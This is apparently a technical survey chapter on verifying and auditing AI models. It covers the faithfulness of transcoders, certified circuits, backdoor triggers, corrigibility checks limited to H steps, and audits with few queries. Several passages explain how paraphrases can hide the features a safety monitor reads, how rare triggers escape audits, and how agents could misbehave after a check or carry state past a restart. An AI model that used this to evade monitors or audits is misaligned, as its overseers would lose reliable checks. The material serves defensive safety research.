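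4. Adjust the matrices and directions to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + ...). The first term penalises errors and the second penalises activity, so a larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Counting active features would be more direct, but a small change in the weights rarely changes the count, so gradient descent has nothing to follow. Some versions simply keep the k largest activations.
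5. Collect the passages on which each feature is most active, and have a person or another language model write a short label for what they share.

A transcoder reads the input to an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, so it imitates a computation, whereas an autoencoder only describes the model's activations at one point. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) examined 50 random features of each type without knowing which was which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features.

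Transcoders let an analyst answer one kind of circuit question with very little computation: how much an earlier feature directly affects a later one. The effect is the earlier feature's activation times a fixed number, which is the dot product of the direction the earlier feature writes and the direction the later feature reads. If these directions are (2, 0, 1) and (1, 3, 1), the fixed number is 3, and an activation of 0.5 contributes 1.5. Because the fixed number doesn't depend on the input, an analyst can compute it from the weights without running the model. Dunefsky and colleagues used a similar calculation to find which tokens most directly excite one GPT-2 feature. The top results included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature detects Polish surnames.

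Other questions stay hard. A transcoder is a ReLU network with one hidden layer, and Soltanalian's hard networks also have only one hidden layer. Determining whether any input activates a certain combination of features can therefore be as hard for the transcoder as for the original model.

### How closely copies match on ordinary text

Recent copies still miss much of what the model computes. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to all later layers, on a model with 8 billion parameters. It left 27% of the variation in the MLP outputs unexplained on new text of the same kind as its training data. When every layer had the same number of active features, the unexplained share exceeded 40% in some middle layers. Letting the copy use more features in those layers reduced that share by less than two percentage points.

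When copies replace every MLP at once, the errors from single layers add up. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that the replacement for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of the prompts. But in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model agreed with the original 98.7% of the time on the prompts under study. The two results come from different models, copies and prompts, so an assessor can't assume either figure holds for a new case.

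For a single prompt, analysts often make the stand-in match the original model by keeping the original's attention patterns and adding a correction to each layer. The match is exact only because these corrections supply what the stand-in misses, and the corrections have no labels.

An average also doesn't show what a stand-in leaves out. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 of the MLPs it studied in an image generator. The new images kept the overall composition and style, but small objects, textures and sharp edges changed. If stand-ins for language models also lose the details first, they are more likely to miss a rare dangerous behaviour than a common harmless one.

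### Right outputs, wrong mechanism

A copy can match the original on its training data and still compute the answer differently. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrated this with a network that returns the absolute value of each number in a list. Olah trained a transcoder to copy the network, using random lists for 95% of the examples and the same list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, for the other 5%. The transcoder developed a feature that responded to this repeated list and reproduced it whole, which the original network does not have. Memorising the list lowered the sparsity penalty because it took one active feature instead of three.

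An analyst reading this copy would conclude that the original had memorised an example. When Olah trained the copy to respond to small input changes as the original did, the false feature disappeared, although some other features remained slightly distorted. Olah presents the work as preliminary and notes that a transcoder imitates only one step at a time, which limits how far its mechanism can differ from the original's.

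Cross-layer transcoders have more ways to depart from the model's computation, because their features can skip layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a small logical network that works in several steps. The transcoder copy replaced those steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts and still matched the network's behaviour. An assessor who used such a copy to check whether a model reasons its way to an answer or looks it up could reach the wrong conclusion.

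### Paraphrases and the top 20 features

Suppose a safety monitor reads the most active features and blocks a request if they concern dangerous biology. The monitor is of little use if a harmless change of wording hides those features. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on copies of models from five open-weight families. They used three levels of paraphrase:

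- minor: a dictionary synonym replaces one word
- medium: synonyms replace all the content words before a chosen target word
- major: a language model rewrites the sentence but keeps the target word

For each sentence, they recorded the activations at the target word under all the paraphrases and drew a box around them, from the lowest to the highest value in each dimension. They then searched the box for the point whose 20 most active features overlapped least with those of the original sentence. The table gives the overlap score (shared features divided by distinct features), averaged over layers.

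| Model and copy | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B, autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
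| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

A score of 0.37 means that about 11 of the 20 features remain, and 0.13 means that about 5 do. Gemma 2 2B has about twenty times as many parameters as GPT-2, and its autoencoder keeps about 17 or 18 features under a minor paraphrase and 14 under a major one. The largest drops that Ladner and Althoff quote, 73% and 95%, come from the worst layer of GPT-2's autoencoder, and the other copies do considerably better.

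These figures describe points in a box, and most such points don't correspond to any sentence, because the box lets each number vary separately while a real paraphrase moves them together. In the paper's most striking example, a request about how someone could "culture a sample", a targeted search removed all four biological features from the top eight. But the search found a set of activations near the sentence and its paraphrases, not a rewording that someone could type. The table shows that the features are fragile within the box, but real paraphrases may disrupt them less.

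### Certifying the gap between model and copy

Stable features don't prove that a copy is faithful. Ladner and Althoff point out that a copy with the same harmless features always active would have a perfect overlap score but be useless. So they also bound the gap δ, the largest difference between any one output value of the copy and the corresponding value of the original, over every point in the box.

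For example, suppose the copy of the payment network computes only the intended rule, ReLU(v + s − 1), and v and s can take any value from 0 to 1. If p is 0, the copy's score is identical to the original's, so δ = 0. If p can be anything up to 0.1, the two missing units add at most 0.1 each, so δ = 0.2. If p can reach 1, the region includes the backdoor, so δ = 2.

For a real layer, Ladner and Althoff join the original and the copy into one network that outputs their difference, then use a verifier to compute an upper bound on the largest difference. A gradient search for inputs where the two differ most gives a lower bound, so the true largest difference lies between the two bounds.

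For the Llama 3.2 1B autoencoder at layer 1, the median lower and upper bounds were 0.055 and 0.225 for minor paraphrases, and 0.19 and 1.9 for major ones. Gaps grew in later layers in every model. In GPT-2 both bounds rose, so loose verification can't fully explain the growth. GPT-2's transcoders generally had larger gaps than its autoencoders, even though the transcoders' top features were more stable.

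### What verification-aware training achieved

Ordinary training minimises the error at recorded activations, while verification-aware training also computes bounds on the error over a whole region and penalises wide bounds. When Ladner and Althoff retrained GPT-2's layer 6 autoencoder this way, the certified gap fell by about 90%. The explanations also got shorter, with the average number of active features falling from 74 to 14.

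The remaining gap was large. Its median was about 50, while the box for the median sentence extended only 0.7 to either side of its centre. This is the bound for the worst of 768 numbers, and many of the others may match much better. Retraining also made the certified gap larger close to ordinary inputs. In a separate test with boxes extending only 0.01, the median was 30 for the retrained copy and 11 for the standard one.

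The method could certify only 2 or 3 of the original top 20 features as staying in the top 20 throughout the box. To certify a feature, it takes the feature's lowest possible activation and counts how many other features could reach at least that level. If 20 or more could, the feature might drop out. In the retrained copy, about 5,600 features could be active somewhere in the average box, so most of the top 20 had many possible replacements. The method also assumes that the other features can all reach their highest activations at once, even if no single point in the box allows that, so more than 3 features may actually stay in the top 20.

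Ladner and Althoff attribute the low number mainly to GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the minor paraphrases. If the model's computation shifts, a faithful copy's features should shift too. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the instability comes from the copy. GPT-2 kept its prediction for the other 79%, and when two tokens are nearly tied, the prediction can change with little else changing inside the model.

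The guarantee also covers only one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff built each layer's box from recorded activations, because bounds carried through the entire model become too loose to use. To combine the layers into one proof, they would have to show that every output computed from one layer's box falls inside the next layer's box. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes are still about five times too small for this.

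### Why the difficulty moves to the copy

Checking whether a copy is faithful to the model on every input is itself computationally hard, even when the copy is very simple. The network g in the monotonicity proof outputs 0 everywhere if a formula is unsatisfiable and reaches 1 somewhere if it is satisfiable. A copy that always outputs 0 stays within ½ of g on every input exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so checking its faithfulness is coNP-hard. An assessor who studies a copy because it is easier to analyze than the model still has to answer the hard question of how closely the two match.

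Ladner and Althoff avoid some of the difficulty in practice by checking one layer and one small region at a time and accepting a bound that may be loose, which makes the running time polynomial. The median check took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop, or 17 minutes for all 12 layers of GPT-2 at one word of one sentence. An assessor can reuse the resulting certificate for any number of questions about the copy in that region. But the certificate doesn't cover sentences outside the region, and covering all of them would bring back the original problem.

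### When a bounded gap is enough

Many assessments don't need a perfect copy. In the payment network with p at most 0.1, the copy gives every unverified account a score of 0. The gap between the copy and the original is at most 0.2, so the original gives these accounts at most 0.2, well below the approval threshold of 1, and refuses them all. The same reasoning would work for a language model if an assessor had a certified gap for the whole model and a safety margin larger than that gap. So far the certificates cover only single layers, and the gaps at layer 6 look too large for most purposes.

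In practice, assessors have measured the average gap between the copy and the model, which can miss a rare backdoor, as averaged Shapley values can. If the trigger phrase appears in one payment in a million, a copy that lacks only the backdoor agrees with the payment network at least 99.9999% of the time. The average also depends on the data used to measure it, and safety assessors most need the copy to be accurate on unusual inputs. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) found that simplified models followed the originals less closely on unfamiliar data, such as code in programming languages absent from training.

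A copy is adequate for generating leads if its gap from the original has been measured. If the copy contains a feature that seems to promote deception, an analyst can alter that feature's direction in the original and see whether the behaviour changes. A strong effect is evidence about the original, even if the copy is poor elsewhere. A weak effect is harder to interpret, because it may be due to the copy. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) repeated one such steering experiment, on how models plan lines of poetry, with several cross-layer transcoders. The best result ranged from a fourfold to a ten-millionfold increase in the probability of the intended outcome. The size depended on the transcoder, not the model, so someone who used only the weakest transcoders would have reported a marginal effect.

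Finding nothing in the copy is even weaker evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that a deception circuit missing from a copy may still exist in the original. The survey also notes that when researchers retrain an autoencoder from a different random start, often fewer than half of its features reappear, and rare features are the least stable. Training several copies and comparing them would reveal some omissions, but not a behaviour that never occurs in the text they were all trained on.

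## Restricting the inputs or the time span covered

Ladner and Althoff could certify their copies only because each check covered a small region of inputs. The same restriction makes other "for all inputs" claims easier to check, including those about the original model. An assessor can limit a claim to inputs close to known ones, to inputs that are likely in practice, or to what a system does in a fixed number of steps. A dangerous behaviour may exist only outside the limit, so it matters whether anything keeps the deployed system within that limit.

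### Certifying a circuit throughout a region

For the plain payment v = 1, s = 1, p = 0, the payment network and the circuit consisting of unit a both give a score of 1. If the inputs can be any real numbers, we can ask whether the two scores stay within 0.2 of each other when each input moves by up to ε from these values. The circuit leaves out units b and c, which can reach ε and 3ε, so the gap can reach 4ε. The circuit passes for ε = 0.05 and fails for ε = 0.1. An analyst who compared the scores only at the plain payment would accept it in both cases.

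In a real network nobody can read the gap off the formulas, so Hadad and colleagues have a verifier check it:

1. Make a copy of the circuit, with every component outside it set to zero.
2. Feed the same input to the full network and to the copy, so that together they form one larger network with two sets of outputs.
3. Ask the verifier whether any input in the region makes the two scores for the correct class differ by more than a tolerance.

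They use this check as the test in greedy removal. For comparison, they also ran the procedure with a test that needs less computation, comparing scores only on the three images the circuit was supposed to explain. The table gives averages over at least 100 such sets per dataset. A filter is a small pattern detector that an image network slides across the picture.

| Dataset | Network | Circuit from the cheap test | Cheap circuits that hold throughout the region | Certified circuit |
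|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 72 filters | 16.5 filters, 0.2 s | 46.5% | 19.2 filters, 2,971 s |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 31 neurons | 12.6 neurons, 0.3 s | 19.2% | 15.8 neurons, 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 28.9 filters, 0.1 s | 27.6% | 29.6 filters, 991 s |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 8 filters | 5.8 filters, 0.01 s | 9.5% | 6.8 filters, 180 s |

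The certified circuits all hold throughout the region because the procedure guarantees it. The more informative results are that most circuits tested only on the chosen images fail, and that a reliable circuit needs only one to three more components. Compared with the circuits tested only on those images, the certified circuits on MNIST included about four extra neurons on average and left out fewer than one. The neurons missed by the simpler test were mostly ones that matter only when an input differs slightly from the chosen images.

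The quick test is a weak baseline because it never tries a nearby image. Testing a few thousand nearby images, or using gradients to search for one that breaks the circuit, would probably reject many of the fragile circuits in far less time, though without a guarantee. The failure rate also depends on what counts as agreement. Of the MNIST circuits found with the quick test, 73% held when Hadad and colleagues required only that the predicted digit keep at least half its lead over the runner-up, but 6% held when they required all ten scores to stay within a fixed tolerance.

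Certified circuits become less useful as explanations as the region grows. In the MNIST results above, each pixel could change by 0.01, normally on a scale from 0 to 1. When pixels could change by 0.05, the average certified circuit contained 28.8 of the 31 neurons, almost the whole network.

Hadad and colleagues also certified circuits with their stricter test, in which removed components can take any value they could have on nearby inputs. On CIFAR-10, these circuits kept about 66 of the 72 filters, and finding one took about an hour and a half. Circuits found with removed filters set to zero or to their averages were nearly as large, at about 65 and 64 filters, but only 46% and 33% of them passed the stricter test. On MNIST, the certified circuits were slightly smaller than the other two kinds, with 17 neurons against 20 and 19.

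These networks are tiny compared with language models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies a circuit for closing quotation marks in a model the size of GPT-2, but only for 1,280 listed prompts. The method first removes the model's normalization steps and replaces some attention heads with short programs. The result therefore applies to the changed model, and an assessor would need further evidence to extend it to the original.

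A planted trigger usually lies outside such a region, because the region allows only small changes and a trigger tends to be a large change to a few inputs, such as a bright square in the corner of an image or p = 1 in the payment network. A certified circuit therefore gives no evidence about such triggers. Even inside the region, the certificate shows only that the circuit and the network agree, and both could be unsafe. Checks on small regions are most useful when small changes are the danger, as with sensor noise or an attacker who can alter an image only slightly.

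### Circuits that stay the same when the examples change

A circuit can also depend too much on which examples the analyst chose. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) guarantee that a circuit stays the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r examples. Their method deletes each example with probability q, runs an existing circuit-finding tool on the rest, and repeats this many times. It keeps only the components that the tool selects in nearly every run.

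The guarantee holds because the random deletion removes all r changed examples with probability q^r, and then the change makes no difference to the run. The share of runs that select a given component can therefore shift by at most 1 − q^r, which is about 0.41 for q = 0.9 and r = 5. With these values, a component selected in more than 95% of runs would still be selected in a majority of runs after any five changes.

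On image classifiers and GPT-2, these circuits had up to 80% fewer components than ordinary ones, and accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images rose by up to 56%. This suggests that the method removes accidental details of the example set. But the method can't distinguish a rare trigger from an accidental detail. If r = 5, an assessor who adds five payments containing the phrase is guaranteed to get the same circuit as before, even though someone looking for a backdoor would want it to change.

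### Limiting explanations to realistic inputs

A small region leaves out most of the inputs a system will receive. A data distribution seems a more natural limit, since few people care what a digit classifier does with pictures of cats. Covering unrealistic inputs can also make an explanation needlessly long. A few pixels may guarantee the answer "0" for every image of a digit but not for every possible pattern of pixels, so a formal sufficient reason, which must hold for every pattern, has to include more pixels.

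*Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) considers only realistic inputs, which it identifies with a second model called a detector. A set of features is then a sufficient reason if every realistic input that shares those feature values gets the same decision. These explanations can be shorter, but finding them can be much harder.

As an extreme example, let N be a ReLU network that refuses some input x. Suppose the detector accepts only x and the inputs that N approves, and the model to be explained is a decision tree that approves only x. The tree is very simple, but to find out whether any realistic input gets a different decision from x, an analyst has to determine whether N approves any input, which is NP-complete.

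Amir and colleagues prove that this happens for a wide range of queries. With a neural detector, finding the smallest change, finding the smallest sufficient reason and counting are all as hard for a decision diagram or a linear model as for a ReLU network. Finding the smallest change is easy for a linear model alone but becomes NP-complete with even a linear detector, because the two together can require a sum to equal an exact target, as in the subset-sum problem.

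Decision trees avoid this if the detector is also a tree. A model with 100 leaves and a detector with 100 leaves combine into a single tree with at most 10,000 leaves, and the usual methods for trees then apply. But a small tree is unlikely to recognise realistic images or text, and Amir and colleagues note that detecting unrealistic inputs is often harder than the original task.

A detector trained on ordinary payments might well classify the rare phrase as unrealistic. The explanation for refusing an unverified payment would then be that v = 0, with no mention of the backdoor. This omission is harmless if the deployed system rejects every input that the same detector classifies as unrealistic, because the backdoor can then never act. Otherwise, the restriction hides a working backdoor. Even if the system has such a filter, an attacker will look for a trigger that the detector accepts, so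 the assessor still has to answer the hard query for all accepted inputs.

### Explanations that hold with a given probability

An assessor can also use a distribution to relax the explanation, requiring it to hold with probability at least δ instead of always. A local explanation is then a set of features whose values keep the decision the same with at least that probability when the other features vary at random. For a global explanation, the probability only has to reach δ on average over all inputs. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) shows that global explanations are often tractable to compute where local ones are not.

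Suppose each feature in the payment network is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The network approves 5/8 of all payments, but only half of those with v = 0. For an approved payment with v = 0 and p = 1, fixing v therefore lowers the probability of approval from 5/8 to 1/2. Adding a feature has made the local explanation worse, which breaks the monotonicity that greedy removal relies on. Finding a local explanation with no superfluous features is NP-hard even for decision trees with independent features.

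The global average never falls when the analyst fixes another feature, because knowing more about an input can't make decisions less predictable on average. It can still make a particular decision less predictable.

| Features fixed | Average probability of the same decision |
|---|---|
| none | 0.53 |
| v | 0.56 |
| v and s | 0.63 |
| p | 0.81 |
| v and p | 0.88 |
| all three | 1 |

Greedy removal therefore works for global explanations. With δ = 0.8, it removes v and s and stops at p. This shows that the phrase does the most to determine the network's decisions, which exposes the backdoor.

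The analyst still has to compute the averages, which is fast for decision trees with independent features. It is also fast for any model that runs quickly, including a neural network, if the distribution is a finite dataset. The analyst runs the model once on each row, then tests a set of features by grouping the rows with the same values for those features and counting how often the decisions within a group match. With 100 features, greedy removal needs about 5,000 such tests and no further runs of the model.

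Bassan and colleagues prove that the corresponding local explanations, which an auditor would use to explain one suspicious decision, remain NP-hard to compute for neural networks and tree ensembles, even on a finite dataset. A model can also have exponentially many global explanations that contain no superfluous features, so two auditors can report different features and both be right.

Bassan and colleagues give approximation guarantees for finding the smallest global explanation, assuming a fixed dataset with independent features. Few real datasets meet this condition, because exact independence requires every combination of the values that occur, which takes at least 2^n rows for n features that vary.

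The choice of distribution determines whether the method finds a backdoor. If only one payment in a million contains the phrase, fixing v and s gives an average of 0.9999985. For δ = 0.99, the explanation is then v and s, without p. If the dataset has 10,000 rows and none contains the phrase, the average for v and s is exactly 1, and the explanation omits p whatever the value of δ. The method is fast because it replaces all possible inputs with the rows of a table, so a trigger missing from the table can't affect the result.

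### A digit classifier with eleven or fifteen necessary blocks

In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) measured exactly how much a dataset can miss, using a small classifier for handwritten digits. Simas divided each image into 16 blocks with four brightness levels, trained a decision tree with 121 leaves, and asked which blocks an auditor could hide and still work out the tree's prediction from the others.

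Simas tried all 65,536 sets of blocks and found that eleven blocks were enough on 510 distinct images he had kept out of training. If the blocks can take any combination of levels, fifteen are needed, all except block 13.

There are 4^16 combinations, or about 4.3 billion, but the tree's structure means the auditor doesn't have to run them all. Each leaf covers a range of values for each block. If two leaves with different predictions have ranges that overlap on every visible block, then two images can look the same on those blocks and still get different predictions. The tree has 121 leaves, so the auditor has at most 7,260 pairs to compare. A general logical circuit has no such shortcut, and Simas proves that checking the removal of even one input is coNP-complete.

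The eleven-block set leaves out four blocks that the full check requires (1, 4, 5 and 14). For each of them, Simas gives two images that differ only in that block and get different predictions. An auditor who relied on the 510 images could therefore wrongly conclude that these four blocks don't matter.

The held-out images also allow five different sets of eleven blocks, while the full range of inputs has a single smallest set. This kind of choice arises when the data lacks some combinations of inputs. For example, if two hazard sensors agree in every recorded case, an auditor can drop either one, but may need both once a case appears where they disagree.

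Simas points out that some of the 4.3 billion combinations don't look like handwriting. The held-out images may be the better guide for a scanner that reads forms filled in by honest people. But if an attacker can send any values to the classifier, the assessor should use the full range, because the attacker's inputs don't need to look like a digit. The example is small, and the tree is only 76.7% accurate, but the gap could be much wider for a model with thousands of inputs.

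### Why nobody can check every agent for all time

An assessor may want to know whether a system that acts over many steps will ever misbehave. No general method can answer this, however much computing time it has. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that no such method exists for corrigible agents, which accept correction and shutdown. The proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program eventually stops, which no program can answer correctly in every case.

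1. Take any program P.
2. Build an agent that runs P one step at a time and does nothing else. If P stops, the agent takes a forbidden action.
3. This agent misbehaves at some point exactly when P stops.
4. A checker that was right about every agent would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

For example, P could search the whole numbers for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture. A checker that could always tell whether the agent was safe would settle the conjecture.

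Many particular agents are still easy to check. If a simple filter blocks the forbidden action whatever the agent does, a short proof shows that the agent will never take it. The argument also depends on unlimited memory. A deterministic agent with fixed memory, in an environment with finitely many states, must eventually return to an earlier situation and repeat itself, so a checker could in principle follow it until then. In practice this is infeasible, because every extra bit of memory doubles the number of possible states.

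### Nayebi's check for a fixed number of steps

Nayebi therefore limits the question to the first H steps and calls an agent safe if its probability of misbehaving during those steps is exactly zero. He claims that a fast randomised algorithm can decide whether an agent is safe in this sense, and that the check can protect private information such as the agent's weights.

The algorithm in his appendix simulates the agent for H steps, records 1 if it misbehaves and 0 if it doesn't, and adds random noise to this number for privacy. It repeats this process enough times that the average is within 1/2 of the true probability of misbehavior, with high confidence. If the average is below 1/4, the algorithm classifies the agent as safe.

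This does not prove the claim. An agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten will usually have an average near 0.1, which is below 1/4, so the algorithm will declare it safe. The stated accuracy also allows the algorithm to declare a perfectly safe agent unsafe, since an error of up to 1/2 permits an average of 0.4. More runs would fix the second problem but not the first, because the average would still be near 0.1.

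A better algorithm is unlikely to exist. An agent could toss a coin for each variable of a logical formula and misbehave if the resulting assignment makes the formula true. Its probability of misbehaving is zero if and only if the formula is unsatisfiable, so deciding whether the probability is exactly zero is coNP-hard, even for agents that act only briefly. If Nayebi's claim held as stated, every problem in NP would have a fast randomised algorithm.

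Any of the following assumptions would close the gap:

- Little randomness. If the agent and its environment are deterministic, a single run of H steps settles the matter. If they use r random bits, 2^r runs do, which is about a million for 20 bits.
- A minimum failure rate. If every unsafe agent misbehaves with probability at least η, about 3/η runs without misbehaviour give 95% confidence that the agent is safe. That is 300 runs for η = 1% and three million for one in a million.
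- A tolerance instead of zero. The assessor accepts agents that misbehave in, say, fewer than 1% of runs, rejects those above 2%, and allows either verdict in between.

Language models normally choose their words at random, so the first assumption rarely holds, although a developer can make some systems deterministic for testing. The second excludes agents with rare triggers, which are often the ones that worry assessors. The third is the most realistic, but it only lets an assessor conclude that a behavior is rare, not that it never occurs.

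All three also require a simulation that matches deployment and a fast way to recognise misbehaviour. Nayebi's definition of corrigibility makes misbehaviour hard to recognise because it requires any new agent the system creates to also follow the rules in all future rounds, some of which may come after step H.

### What the privacy guarantee covers

The noise means the check needs many more runs. Nayebi's proof sets the privacy level with a number ε of at most 1, where smaller values mean more privacy and more noise. Even at ε = 1, the noise added to each run is larger than the difference between the 0 and 1 it hides. Telling an agent that never misbehaves from one that misbehaves in 1% of runs would take roughly 200,000 runs, compared with about 300 without noise.

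The guarantee also covers each run separately. If every run depends on the same secret, such as the weights, the possible leakage adds up across runs. A smaller ε makes the guarantee for each run stricter, but it also increases the number of runs in the proof so quickly that overall protection may not improve.

Nayebi also calls the check a zero-knowledge proof, which normally means a proof that convinces a verifier of a fact without revealing anything else. In his version, the developer sends no messages and the verifier runs the test. This reveals nothing new only because the verifier already has the agent, so a developer who wants to keep the weights from an auditor would need a different method.

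### Misbehaviour after the last step

An agent that counts its steps, reads the date or waits for a particular event can behave perfectly for H steps and misbehave at the next one. The payment network would pass any check of its first 1,000 payments if unit b became active only at payment 1,001, and an attacker would lose very little by waiting that long. Nayebi compares his horizon to current red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour over thousands of tokens, and he lists agents that use tools for hours as a remaining challenge.

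Longer checks are feasible because the compute needed for a run grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Enlarging a region of inputs can increase the compute needed for verification much faster than that. However large H is, a check of H steps can miss behavior that starts later, so the limit works best if the operator enforces it by shutting the system down after H steps and restarting it with its memory cleared.

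Restarting the agent helps only if nothing carries over from one period to the next. An agent that can write files, send itself messages or leave another program running may begin the next period in a situation the check didn't cover. The assessor then has to show that the agent is safe for H steps from every situation it could have left behind, which is another "for all" question.

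## Auditing from outside with a limited number of queries

Nayebi's check runs an agent without looking inside it, and many auditors can only test systems this way. Each input they submit counts as one query, and developers can charge for queries or limit how many an auditor makes. The number of queries therefore matters more than computing time, because more computation can't settle a question that the outputs seen so far leave open.

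### What 3,000 clean tests support

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of the inputs from some distribution. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent random tests is (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.1%, it falls below 5% at 2,995 tests. About 3,000 tests without a failure therefore support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate on that distribution is below 0.1%. The 3/η runs needed to check an agent come from the same calculation, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

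This claim is modest, because a model that people use a million times a day could satisfy it and still fail almost 1,000 times a day. If one of the 3,000 tests does fail, the limit rises only to about 0.16%, but the auditor has an input that makes the model fail, which may be more useful than the estimate.

The limit also holds only for the distribution the auditor sampled. If some inputs are up to 100 times as common in use as in the tests, the limit from the same 3,000 tests rises to 10%. The tests give no limit if an attacker submits only trigger inputs.

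Comparing two rates takes more tests than bounding a single rate that is close to zero. To estimate the difference between two groups' approval rates to within one percentage point, an auditor needs about 19,000 people from each group if both rates are near 50%. This number is proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, so halving ε quadruples it.

### Models that differ only in rare places

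An auditor can choose queries deliberately instead of drawing them at random, but for some families of models even the best choice hardly helps. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) prove this in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*. They study reinforcement learning, where many policies can earn the same reward and still behave differently in rare situations.

In their main example, an agent enters one of M corridors at random, and every action earns the same reward. Candidate policy i behaves unusually in corridor i and normally everywhere else. The auditor knows all M candidates, considers them equally likely and wants to find out which one the developer deployed. For each query, the auditor names a place in a corridor and receives the exact probabilities of the deployed policy's actions there.

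Let b be the largest number of candidates that one query can expose through an unusual answer. In the corridors, b = 1. The bound then follows in three steps:

1. With n queries the auditor can expose at most nb of the M candidates. The deployed policy is one of them with probability at most nb/M, and in that case the auditor may identify it.
2. Otherwise every answer is normal and at least M − nb candidates remain. The auditor has to guess, and is right with probability at most 1/(M − nb).
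3. The chance of success is therefore at most nb/M + (M − nb)/M × 1/(M − nb) = (nb + 1)/M.

With a million candidates and b = 1, a 90% chance of success requires n + 1 to be at least 900,000, which means 899,999 queries.

| Candidates (M) | Exposed per query (b) | Queries needed for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 | 921 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 899,999 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | at least 900 |
| 2^40 (a trigger of 40 particular bits) | 1 | about 10^12 |

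An auditor who only wants to know whether any corridor hides unusual behaviour faces nearly the same search, because n queries find that corridor with probability n/M. The corridors have no structure for the auditor to exploit. Finding a trigger is hard even with full access to the weights (Sigma-2-P-complete), but with that access a good algorithm might still exploit the structure of a particular network.

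The bound depends on the auditor not knowing which candidates are more likely. An auditor who knows that attackers tend to use short phrases can try those first. This helps against a careless attacker, but much less against one who picks the trigger at random.

### When each answer is noisy

A query normally returns one sampled action rather than exact probabilities, and the unusual behaviour may make some action only slightly more likely. Shihab and colleagues show that the number of samples must then grow in proportion to M/β, where β measures how much evidence one sample from the right place provides (the Kullback–Leibler divergence between normal and unusual behaviour). Because the samples are spread over M places, on average only one in M provides any evidence.

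Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with equal probability at all but one of 1,024 places. At the remaining place, it chooses the first action 52% of the time. Leaving out constant factors, the formula gives 2.6 million samples. A practical scan that keeps false alarms rare would take about 89 million. If the agent instead chooses the first action 54% of the time at that place, both figures fall to a quarter.

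An audit needs far fewer samples when there are few places to check. Shihab and colleagues applied the formula to trained agents that steer a simulated robot through a maze, after changing the agents' behaviour at one of the candidate places. With 20 candidate places and a large change, the formula gives 40 samples, and the practical scan needs 600. With 160 places and a change one fifth as large, the formula gives 8,000, and the scan needs about 203,000.

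### Large families that are easy to audit

An audit can take few queries even when there are many candidates. An 8 × 8 grid has 3,432 shortest routes between opposite corners, and an agent that takes any of them earns the full reward. An auditor can identify the agent's route with 14 queries by asking for its move at the start, following that move, and repeating this at each new square. Half the routes go right at the first square and half go down, so the first answer eliminates 1,716 candidates, whereas a normal answer in the corridors eliminates only one.

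A developer can also shrink the family by penalising departures from a trusted reference policy during training. On a 6 × 6 grid with 252 shortest routes, Shihab and colleagues found that a moderate penalty left 16 acceptable routes and a strong one left only the reference route. But the reference has to be safe, and the auditor has to know that the developer applied the penalty, which a saboteur would not have done.

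### Assuming that the model belongs to a known family

An auditor who knows that a model belongs to a simple family can do far better than random testing. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose income reaches some threshold, and there are 1,000 possible income levels. Binary search finds the threshold in at most ten queries. The auditor then knows the decision for every applicant and can calculate any property of the model exactly, including how its approval rate differs between groups.

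As in the payment network, this method can miss a backdoor. If the lender's model also approves anyone who mentions a certain phrase, the ten answers look the same as they would without the backdoor, so the auditor needs some other reason to believe the assumption.

Much of the theory of auditing with limited queries comes from research on fairness, perhaps because the property is easy to define. The usual measure is the parity gap, the difference between two groups' approval rates. In a framework by Yan and Zhang, the developer tells the auditor which family the model belongs to. After the audit, the developer may switch to any other model in the family that gives the same answers to the audit queries. The audit is robust if no such switch can change the parity gap by more than a small amount.

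This robustness is impossible for flexible families. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that if the family can fit any set of decisions, no strategy for choosing queries beats random sampling. Each answer then tells the auditor about only one person. If the auditor checks 100 of the 1,000 members of each group, the developer can still change the decisions for the other 900, so each group's approval rate could end up anywhere in a range 90 percentage points wide. Random sampling estimates the gap between the groups' approval rates for the model that answered the queries, but it can't ensure that the developer keeps using that model.

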